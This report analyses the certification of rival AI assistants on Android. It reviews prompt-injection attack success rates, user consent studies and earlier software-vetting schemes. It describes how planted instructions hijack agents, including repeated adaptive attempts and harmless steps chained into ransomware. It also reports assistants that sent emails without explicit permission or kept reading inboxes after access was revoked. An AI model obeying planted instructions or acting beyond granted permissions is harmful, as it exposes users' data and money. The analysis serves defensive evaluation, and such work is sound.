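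These results need two qualifications. The researchers switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and the attacker's goals were harmless. They chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows an attacker's instructions when it has no harm-related reason to refuse. A model might follow a planted request to log a blood pressure reading but refuse one to empty a bank account. However, Kurakin and colleagues point out that several harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine steps, but together they amount to ransomware.

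The same paper includes a small test with Google's outer defences switched on. The attacker, GLM-5.3, had up to 25 tries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios and hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them. In the main test, attacks hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios. The defences may explain much of that gap, but the attacker in the smaller test was also weaker, had far fewer tries and pursued openly malicious goals.

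### What the developers report

AI companies publish some attack success rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests before release. The cards measure such different things that using them to rank companies would mean little. VentureBeat compared them in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection tests for four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only connections to outside services and gave a single score against known attacks. Google had published no such test for Gemini 3.

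Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, write that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That figure may understate the risk from new attacks. In their own experiment, the model that resisted nearly all the old attacks failed in a third of the scenarios when a capable attacker wrote new ones.

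Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Anthropic's figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks broke through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate is lower, presumably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. Treating attempts as independent can therefore overstate the danger to users.

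The best published result is for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios resemble real attacks, by the rule of three this result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The result applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, calls that model its most robust to date on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

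How much of the protection comes from the software around the model? Anthropic measured this for its browser agent, with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Model alone | With the earlier safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
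| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 did not change the rate for the model alone, while the improved safeguards cut the rate for every model by at least four-fifths. Many small developers of third-party assistants rent a model from a larger company. If Tern's maker rents the model without the safeguards, Tern may be several times easier to hijack than the product whose test results the maker quotes, so a certifier has to test the finished assistant.

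Training and filtering both let some attacks through. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training had made Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions without making it much worse at ordinary tasks, but added that "no model is completely immune". Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that also limit what a fooled agent can do, which is the aim of least privilege.

### Whether the risk is falling

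The percentages so far measure different things. A contest rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, the agent swarm's rate is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds after hundreds of attempts, and the phone benchmark uses one fixed text per task. Comparing 0.5% with 34% or 47.5% therefore does not show whether there has been progress. Comparing an older and a newer model on the same test is more useful.

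| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful contest attacks, replayed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
| Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Agent swarm, up to 150 attempts | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 66% |
| Agent swarm, up to 320 attempts | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 99% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 90% |

The newer model does better in every comparison. The first row somewhat overstates Gemini 3 Pro's advantage, because the replayed attacks included some that contestants had written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those made up at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks. Even if all of them had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other attacks would still have succeeded against it about 36% of the time.

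The swarm results are less encouraging. Gemini 3.8 Flash resists attacks much better than 3.6 Flash when the attacker has 150 tries, but only slightly better when it has 320. This suggests that the newer model mostly delays a determined attacker rather than stopping one. Delay has some value, since each extra try costs money and gives a monitoring system another chance to detect the attack.

Attackers also get better models. Kurakin and colleagues' results include attacks on each Gemini model by copies of itself, so attacker and defender improved together. Within 150 tries, the attacks succeeded in 83 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18 against 3.7 Flash, 27 against 3.8 Flash and 13 against 4 Argon. The big improvement came with 3.7 Flash, and later changes were small and uneven. So although the risk from any given attack is falling quickly, the risk from an attacker who keeps upgrading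 is falling much more slowly, if at all. The British agency's prediction that developers may never properly solve prompt injection has held up so far, although the best systems are now far harder to hijack than those of 2025.

### Declining a harmful request

An assistant can also prevent harm by refusing what its own user asks. On a phone, this matters most when the person behind the request is not the one it would harm. A jealous partner who picks up Ines's unlocked phone might ask Tern to forward her messages, or a scammer might coach her into requesting a payment.

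MobileSafetyBench, which Juyong Lee and colleagues first published in 2024, used Android emulators to study agents whose users gave them malicious instructions. For current models, Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers coding and computer use, not phones. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests in both settings about as often as other recent Claude models. But it also reports that the model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to go along with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

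The second weakness is the more worrying one for a phone. "It's my phone and I've forgotten the code" is such a claim, and the assistant usually cannot check it. An agent on a computer can at least recognize a request for malicious software from the request itself, but forwarding a week of messages is an ordinary request that only the circumstances make abusive.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that phone agents refuse some actions, even when the instruction comes from planted text. Attacks that would expose someone to physical danger or spread harmful content generally succeeded less often than others. Attacks that disclosed private information, made up content or disrupted the user's affairs succeeded often with most of the agents, apparently because they looked like normal work. Financial harm was much less common than these, except with Gemini 3 Pro.

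Refusals therefore add useful protection against flagrant harm but only weak protection against leaks. They also do little to stop a malicious developer, who can retrain an open-weight model so that it never refuses.

### From the test to a phone

Each of these figures is the chance that an attack succeeds once an attacker has put malicious content in front of the agent. Most messages, web pages and invitations contain no such content, so the figures do not give a phone owner's overall chance of suffering an attack. That also depends on how often real attackers try, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

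Several test conditions make the agents look worse than a finished product would. The phone benchmark left out safety instructions, and the swarm experiment left out Google's filters. For most models in the public contest, the organisers also switched off extended reasoning. In the one model that Dziemian and colleagues tried both ways, reasoning lowered the success rate of replayed attacks from 35% to 30%. (In the phone benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with reasoning, but that difference was small enough to be chance.)

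The attackers in the contest also had advantages that a stranger messaging Ines would lack. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That bound doesn't cover SafeBreach's method, which needed the user to reply. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm also got a score after every try, which a criminal could get only by practising on his own copy of the assistant.

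In other respects, real attackers could do better than those in the tests. The phone benchmark did not revise its attack texts when they failed, so its figures of 40% to 67% could rise against an attacker who adapts. Criminals can also spend longer than the three weeks the contest lasted, and a working attack on millions of banking customers might earn them far more than the $40,000 prize fund the contestants shared.

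Simulated apps could make attacks look more or less successful than they would be on a real phone. An emulator has a handful of prepared messages, while a real phone may have years of chats, and that clutter might distract an agent from a planted instruction or give an attacker more places to hide one. Tests on products as sold would settle more than further argument. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one such test, a three-week Gray Swan contest that offers large prizes for attacks on agents running in their commercial software.

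The comparisons between models probably carry over better than the absolute rates, and they do not support the idea that the platform owner's assistant is naturally the safest. A Gemini model was the easiest to hijack in both the 2025 contest and the phone benchmark. A year after that contest, a newer Gemini model was the most resistant in Google DeepMind's own tests, which included no Claude or GPT model. The order can evidently change within a year, so a rival could add less risk than Gemini or much more, depending on which model it uses at the time. To save money, a small developer might choose one of the open-weight models that failed to resist attack in 99 scenarios out of 100.

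A certifier could detect differences of that size well within four weeks if it attacks with a strong enough model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood up to 150 tries in each of the 100 scenarios and would have passed. When Argon was both attacker and defender, with the same number of tries, the defender failed in 13 scenarios.

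## Studies of whether users can give meaningful consent

Ines has to approve each feature Tern uses, however well Tern resists attacks, and for the six open features her consent is the main safeguard. Tapping "allow" protects her if she has read the request, understands what it covers, and isn't being told what to press, but the tap itself shows only that somebody touched the screen. Researchers have tested users' attention and understanding since the early 2010s, first with ordinary Android apps and more recently with agents.

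### What people made of app permissions

Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 people about these lists and observed 25 people installing apps in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

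Even people who had accepted an app's list of permissions often disliked how the app used them. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people modified phones for a week, logged each time an app used a protected resource, and then showed participants examples. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and on average participants wanted to block about a third of the requests. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while a participant was playing solitaire.

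Android has since moved from listing permissions at installation to prompting users when an app requests sensitive data, as *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) describes. Android 11 also added an "only this time" option. A prompt in the middle of a task gives users some context, and they use it when deciding whether to grant permission. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries for 30 days and found them more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. They also denied requests about half as often when the app gave an explanation, which helps dishonest developers get permission as well as honest ones.

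Users still understood permissions poorly under the newer design. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021) combined the settings of 4,636 Android users with 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people. Only about 6% of users could work out from the system's wording what a group of permissions covered.

People's accounts of their own caution are also a poor guide to how they behave. In *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020), 79.6% of the 60 participants said they had refused to install an app because of its permissions, but this happened only once during the experiment. The participants had less at stake than on their own phones, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any survey that asks people whether they would turn down an intrusive assistant.

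### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest figures on agents come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users judge the requests well, since it would be the same if 3% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those.

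Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like consent fatigue, the tendency to approve frequent requests without reading them. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the faster clickers.

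An automated check that uses a separate model to review each command blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the check the default and says that customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also knew they were in a test environment and had no project of their own at risk. Both facts probably widen the gap between the testers and the check, but they seem unlikely to explain all 75 percentage points of it.

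*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to Ines's situation. Its 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

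Yan compared three ways of asking. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

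| Design | Prompts per person | Share of the unrequested actions blocked | Share approved when the user saw a prompt | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everybody let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Yan counts any action outside the task as overreach, even if it does no harm, and no real money or data was at risk. The approvals to read private messages are harder to dismiss. Even in the most cautious group, 12 of 34 people let the assistant read them, though the task didn't require it.

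Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control. Of the 35 who had written their own rules, 33 approved at least one action they had not requested.

### Whether people can tell what they have allowed

An agent works out its steps as it goes, so even its developer may not know in advance which data a request will need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could judge which data was needed. They had 205 people train an imaginary assistant and asked them which data it needed for each job. A quarter of the permission questions included unnecessary items.

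Participants shared an unnecessary item 78.2% of the time when they thought it was needed, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. A good part of the over-sharing therefore came from misjudging what the task required, and a dishonest assistant can encourage that mistake by claiming to need the data. Nobody made the right choice for every item, and fewer than one person in five did so for 90% of them. The researchers had asked about privacy beforehand and attached a warning to every question, which would normally make people more careful than they are at home.

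People guarded what they saw as sensitive. They withheld social security numbers in 46.3% of cases and passport information in 54.0%, even when the job required them. They were careless with items whose purpose was unclear, such as the name of a Slack workspace.

A permission prompt can tell users too little for them to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that such prompts had played a part in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, a few of which were also among the 31, users had turned the prompts off or otherwise let the agent approve its own actions. The study covered only reports of trouble, so it does not show what share of all users do this. In screen automation, an agent's taps would be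 even harder to describe usefully in a prompt.

Ines might not catch Tern's mistakes by checking its work afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found the mistakes that caused a visible failure, but they often missed those that left everything apparently working, and stayed highly confident. Booking a table for the wrong Friday would be a mistake of the second type, because the confirmation looks exactly like a correct one.

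Better displays have not yet solved the problem of meaningful consent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. It recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user has asked it to do.

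Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that illustrates that distinction. The researcher told ChatGPT only to "continue", and it sent emails from the researcher's account without explicit permission. The instruction was ambiguous because a person looking at a draft may mean "keep writing", while the next step in the assistant's plan may be to send it.

If the account is accurate, one report is enough to show that this can happen. It doesn't show how often, because people are unlikely to write to *Nature* when an assistant asks first. Bologa's one-sentence summary also leaves unclear whether the researcher had earlier given ChatGPT some general permission to send mail. ChatGPT's mode may also matter. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission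 setting, but they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that its agent mode operates.

The account is more useful as the basis for a test than as evidence of how often Tern sends unfinished emails. A certifier could give Tern a few hundred half-written emails, reply "continue" to each, and count how many it sends.

Withdrawing consent can fail too. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident database, records that an assistant in private testing kept reading users' inboxes after they revoked its access. Android can cut off access that runs through the phone, but not a direct connection between the assistant's servers and an email account, and it cannot delete data the company has already copied.

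### Whether asking less often works better

At 18 prompts a day, Ines would answer about 6,570 a year. Yan's second group directly tested one way to reduce that number, letting harmless actions through to save the user's attention for dangerous ones, and the result is discouraging. Seven of the group's ten prompts concerned actions the user had not requested, and people still approved 46.1% of those, against 40.3% in the group that was prompted about every action. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made anyone more discerning.

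Standing rules did worse because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which felt cautious but only postponed the decision. All the requests for private information in the simulated day were unnecessary, so "never" would have had no downside, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. When they wrote the rules, they could not have known that these requests would be unnecessary. Yan's data do not show why this group then approved more of the requests it saw.

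Checks at chosen points help with ordinary mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made errors during long tasks. With checks spaced through the task, people finished in 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the spaced checks. The study did not compare spaced checks with constant prompts. It measured time and preference on errors that people could fix by redoing a step, which would not work for a message that Tern has already sent to Ines's employer.

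In Anthropic's experiment, the design that caught most of the dangerous commands used an automated check to block them without first asking the user. The agent then had to find another way or go to the user. In Yan's trial, a model also spotted all the actions that went too far, but it left the decision to a person, who often approved them. If both results carry over to phones, Android would protect Ines better by blocking some combinations of actions, such as reading a stranger's message and then forwarding her inbox, than by asking her about them, even at a well-chosen moment.

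But an automatic reviewer again raises the problem of who controls it. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or adjust. If Google ran the reviewer for rivals' assistants, it could make Tern look clumsy by blocking too much. Wu and colleagues instead propose a reviewer that learns each user's preferences, and theirs predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But the people it learned from over-shared, so such a reviewer would learn to over-share too.

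### Consent with a scammer on the line

All these studies assume that users make up their own minds. But phone scammers often talk people into changing default security settings or granting an app elevated permissions, according to Google research described in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025). The post gives no figures for how many people scammers reach or how many comply.

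The victim of such a call may well read the prompt, but a caller who seems to be an expert is explaining why the warning doesn't apply to her. Clearer wording therefore offers limited protection, and Google has turned to blocking some actions during calls. When the other person is not in the user's contacts, Android now stops the user from turning off the malware scanner Play Protect during the call. On Android 16, it also stops the user from installing an app from outside the store for the first time and from granting an app the accessibility permissions that SharkBot misused.

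A related feature warns users who open a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number. It offers to end the call and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* reports that the British trial "helped thousands of users end calls" that could have cost them a lot of money. It does not report how many people saw the warning and continued, so those who ended their calls could be most of the people warned or a small minority.

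A scammer who can coach a victim through the accessibility settings can also coach her through the certification opt-out, and the same block would stop both during the call. A determined caller would presumably tell her to save his number as a contact first, or to hang up, change the setting and wait for him to call back. Some victims would use the time between calls to think or to phone a relative.

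Google could more easily justify such a block to the Commission if it published numbers from its own trials. The share of warned users who end the call and the share who lose money anyway would be more informative about the opt-out than anything in its public objection so far.

In making that objection, Kleidermacher and Liderman cite surveys in which 73% of respondents had experienced an online scam or attack in the past year, 68% received a scam call every week and 44% encountered a mobile scam every day. They put the losses at $442 billion in one year and also at roughly 1% of global GDP, although $442 billion is closer to 0.4%. The survey behind the 44% figure also found that 36% of people had fallen for a mobile scam and that about half of those had lost money.

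These figures show that fraud is common and costly. They count the scams people encountered and the money they lost, whatever the method. That includes cases that neither certification nor an opt-out would have affected, such as a victim typing her card number into a fake parcel-delivery page. None of the figures separately counts people whom a caller coached into granting a permission, so they cannot show how much fraud the opt-out would add.

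### People nobody asked

When Ines lets Tern read her messages, she also decides for everyone who wrote them. Across Yan's three groups, participants saw 101 requests to read private messages and approved 48. Wu and colleagues' participants were more protective of a child's name, which they withheld 65.1% of the time. People evidently consider others when a prompt makes them think of somebody in particular, but a request to "read messages" doesn't name anyone.

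Microphone access can affect people who have never contacted the phone's owner. Suppose one person in ten keeps an assistant listening continuously, and a man who refuses to use one has dinner with six other people. If their choices are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one phone at the table is listening to him (1 − 0.9⁶). The dot that indicates an active microphone appears on the owner's screen, where the man is unlikely to see it.

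Apple's warnings about accidental recording apply equally to a phone maker's own assistant. The studies of consent don't address this risk to bystanders, because they test only the person who sees the prompt. Bystanders must rely on protections that work without their knowledge. An assistant can process sound on the phone and discard it, start recording only after its wake word, or leave out of its memory anything said by a voice it does not recognise. Certification could require some of these measures for the restricted features, but the continuous microphone feed is an open feature, so those requirements would not cover it.

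### Choosing a more private assistant

Supporters of access answer that consent includes choosing whom to trust. Bologa points out that users may be stuck with a provider whose data practices they distrust, and that a rival could keep data on the phone, collect less of it or offer clearer controls. The rival can compete only if it gets the same calendar access and tools. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, said in the European Commission's press release that the decision would provide choice "while protecting the user's privacy".

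The older experiments give some reason to doubt that users can give meaningful consent. In the 2020 study, 48% of participants put an app's features ahead of everything else, including its permissions. Bologa herself accepts that people may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording secure.

Choosing an assistant is easier than answering its prompts, however. Ines chooses one perhaps once every year or two, and a consumer magazine or a knowledgeable friend can help her, whereas nobody can advise her on 6,570 prompts. Researchers can also check a company's promise to process messages on the phone itself by watching what the app sends out, but nobody can check a user's impression that she is in control.

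The same experiments found that refusing requests can hinder the user's own task. Yan's most cautious group turned down about 6% of the actions that their task required, and many of Wu and colleagues' participants withheld passport details that the assistant needed to make a booking. If regulators kept rival assistants out because people approve requests too readily, Gemini's users would still be approving Gemini's requests. A person who wanted an assistant that never sent her messages to a server would then depend on Google to make one.

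## The record of earlier vetting schemes

Users approve most of what an assistant asks for, so their safety depends heavily on whether someone keeps bad assistants from reaching them. Platform owners, regulators and private certifiers have tried to screen out other bad software since the 1990s. Their schemes didn't examine AI agents that can operate a phone, but unlike Android's certification scheme, they already have results.

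### What Google Play lets through

Google reviews every app before publishing it on Google Play, its official Android store. It runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and continues to recheck it after publication. In 2025 Google blocked 1.75 million apps from the store for breaking its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It also stopped 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

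TechSpot notes that the first two figures were much higher in 2024, at 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts. The drop may have happened because Google's defences discouraged bad developers from trying, as Google claims, but it could also mean that reviewers had become worse at spotting bad apps. Apps are also rejected for reasons other than malware, and a broken link to a privacy policy is a common one.

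Most evidence of what gets past the review comes from security companies, which sell protection against it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malware-Laden Apps Downloaded 42 Million Times From Google Play* reports the company Zscaler's count for the year to May 2025. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Abel, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), from the security company HUMAN, describes SlopAds, a group of apps that secretly loaded adverts to collect advertisers' money. TechRepublic's *50 Google Play Apps Linked to ‘NoVoice’ Malware Reached 2.3M Downloads* (2026) covers malware that took sensitive data from phones with outdated software. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) describes the most recent large case.

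| Case | Apps | Reach | Average per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's count for one year | 239 | 42 million downloads | 176,000 |
| SlopAds | 224 | 38 million downloads | 170,000 |
| NoVoice | 50 | 2.3 million downloads | 46,000 |
| Fake apps, October 2026 | More than 1,900 | More than 500,000 devices | About 260 |

The case with the most apps reached the fewest users. A certifier could therefore do more damage by admitting one popular malicious assistant than by admitting a hundred obscure ones.

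Google usually removes bad apps once researchers report them, but it can take a long time for anyone to do so. According to heise online's *Millions of Downloads*, the GhostAd adware apps stayed on Play from the beginning of October, even though user reviews described constant adverts and icons that vanished when people tried to uninstall the apps. Malware can also return after it is removed. Fortune (2017) reported that after Google removed the ExpensiveWall malware, another version got into the store and reached 5,000 devices in the four days before Google removed it.

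Google publishes no rate of wrongful rejections, and Wolters Kluwer gives no rate for Play Protect's mistaken malware warnings. In the best-known dispute, Play Protect flagged Aptoide, a rival app store, as harmful. Aptoide said it lost 2.2 million users in 60 days as a result, and in 2018 it won a court order in Portugal against removals of its app. Such cases are hard to judge from outside because Google may have sincerely regarded a store with weaker checks as dangerous.

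### Apps from elsewhere

The best independent comparison is *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020). Its data, from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019, are now seven years old. For each route by which apps reached the devices, it measured the share that were "unwanted", meaning malware or nuisances such as adware.

- **Google Play:** 0.6% of installs were unwanted.
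- **Other app stores:** 3.2%.
- **Downloads from the web:** 3.8%.

Google Play still delivered 67% of unwanted installs, because 87% of all installs came from it. At Play's rate, someone who installs 40 apps has a 21% chance of getting at least one unwanted app, if the risks are independent.

Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with over 90 times as much malware from sideloaded sources, meaning those outside an app store's normal installation, as on Google Play. It doesn't explain whether this compares rates or totals. Google also removes any malware it recognises from Play, so its own store's figure is low almost by definition. The ratio of about five in Kotzias and colleagues' study is a better guide to what review achieves, although the study covers a wider range of unwanted apps.

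That ratio does not measure the effect of review alone, since dishonest developers may prefer stores where they expect less scrutiny. Kotzias and colleagues also found that Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Play, while users of some other large stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. These findings give some support to letting outside bodies certify assistants, provided that Google or the Commission can exclude careless certifiers.

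The study also bears on Google's claim that phone makers' existing checks keep assistants safe. Software preinstalled by manufacturers or mobile networks was responsible for 6% of unwanted installs. Kotzias and colleagues suspect the companies were earning advertising money from phones they had already sold. Manufacturers have more reason to be careful with a prominent AI partner, but they haven't always put users first when vetting software.

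### Limits on the accessibility permissions

The accessibility functions that SharkBot misused are Android's closest existing equivalent to screen automation. Google has struggled to stop criminals from using them without also blocking useful apps.

In November 2017, Google told developers that it would remove apps from its Play store if they used Android's accessibility functions for anything except helping people with disabilities. Password managers and automation tools depended on the same functions, and Google paused the plan a month later after developers protested. The rule would have excluded these legitimate apps, while a criminal could simply have claimed that an app helped people with disabilities.

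With Android 13, released in 2022, Google then began restricting access to the accessibility functions for apps installed from outside a store. Criminals responded by installing malware with the method legitimate stores use, so that Android did not apply the restriction. In 2023 the security company ThreatFabric described SecuriDropper, a service that did this.

Play Protect now also blocks users from installing an app from a browser or messaging service if the app requests certain sensitive permissions. In Google's first trial, in Singapore, those permissions included accessibility. According to Google, the block stopped 266 million installation attempts in 2025, involving 872,000 different apps.

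These large numbers count attempts that matched a rule, which a legitimate app from its developer's own website could also match. Google doesn't report how many legitimate apps did. Google's controls also haven't ended this kind of crime. In December 2026, Gizchina's *Malicious Apps* listed a new Android threat, TZRat, that can secretly stream the phone's screen and steal passwords.

### Apple's notarisation

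Notarisation is Apple's check on apps from outside its own store. On the Mac, it is an automated scan for malicious software. The version Apple introduced for iPhone apps in the EU in 2024 also involves human reviewers.

In August 2020, the researchers Peter Dantini and Patrick Wardle found that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common family of Mac adware. Apple revoked the approval, which blocked those files, but within days the same campaign was distributing new files that Apple had also notarised.

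Notarisation has also held up harmless apps. In June 2024, Apple refused to notarise UTM SE, which lets an iPhone run old computer operating systems, but accepted it into its own store the following month. In July 2024, Epic Games, which was in a long legal fight with Apple, said Apple had twice rejected its rival app store because an "install" button and a label looked too much like Apple's. Apple approved the store soon after Epic complained in public. Neither dispute was about malware. A ten-person assistant company probably could not attract worldwide attention within hours, as Epic could.

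### Browser extensions and apps that read email

A browser extension can often read and change the pages a user visits, so it can work inside their accounts much as an assistant would. Google reviews extensions before publishing them in its Chrome store. Even so, 108 malicious extensions took Google login credentials and Telegram sessions from 20,000 users, as Gizchina reported in April 2026.

A trustworthy extension can also become harmful after it is sold. In 2020, the developer of the Great Suspender, which had about two million users, sold it to an undisclosed buyer. Users later found that the new owner had added hidden tracking and a way to run code from elsewhere, and Google disabled the extension in February 2021. The certification conditions on a developer's reputation would address a sale like this only if they covered changes of ownership.

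Cyberhaven, a security firm, distributed malicious code without intending to. On Christmas Eve 2024, attackers tricked an employee into giving them access to the company's Chrome store account and uploaded a malicious version of its extension. It passed Google's review and reached some of the extension's roughly 400,000 users. It was available for about a day before Cyberhaven discovered and replaced it. Cyberhaven's good record and security team did not prevent the attack, but they probably shortened it.

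Google's scheme for apps that read Gmail closely resembles the planned certification. Since 2019, Google has required many of these apps to pass a yearly security assessment by an outside assessor it has approved. It originally estimated the cost at $15,000 to $75,000 or more. IFTTT, which connects online services, dropped most of its Gmail functions in March 2019 instead of rebuilding them to meet the new policy. A volunteer project would have found the fee even harder to justify. There seems to be no public count of assessed apps that later misused or leaked email, which makes the scheme's benefit harder to judge than its cost.

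Revoking an app's access quickly can limit the harm it does. In May 2017, an app falsely calling itself Google Docs used a genuine Google permission screen to ask people for access to their Gmail accounts. Many people agreed, and the app emailed itself to their contacts. Google stopped the attack in about an hour, after it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. It could act so quickly because it controlled the app's access. Google could cut off a certified assistant from the restricted features in the same way, if somebody noticed the problem and the company was entitled to act.

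### Certificates that went to the wrong websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay for a seal certifying that they were trustworthy. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites deserved their seals. He used data on roughly half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for emails, installed downloads and recorded which sites sent spam or spyware.

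| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

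Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to seek a certificate. An honest shop gained something from a seal, but a spyware company gained more, and the weak checks did little to stop it. The problem grew as the scheme did. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (He judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.)

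TRUSTe was also slow to correct its mistakes. It revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify untrustworthy ones.

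A fairer criticism is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had not promised to check, such as bundled spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Ines might make the same mistake as those users if she read a certificate for Tern as a promise that it makes few errors.

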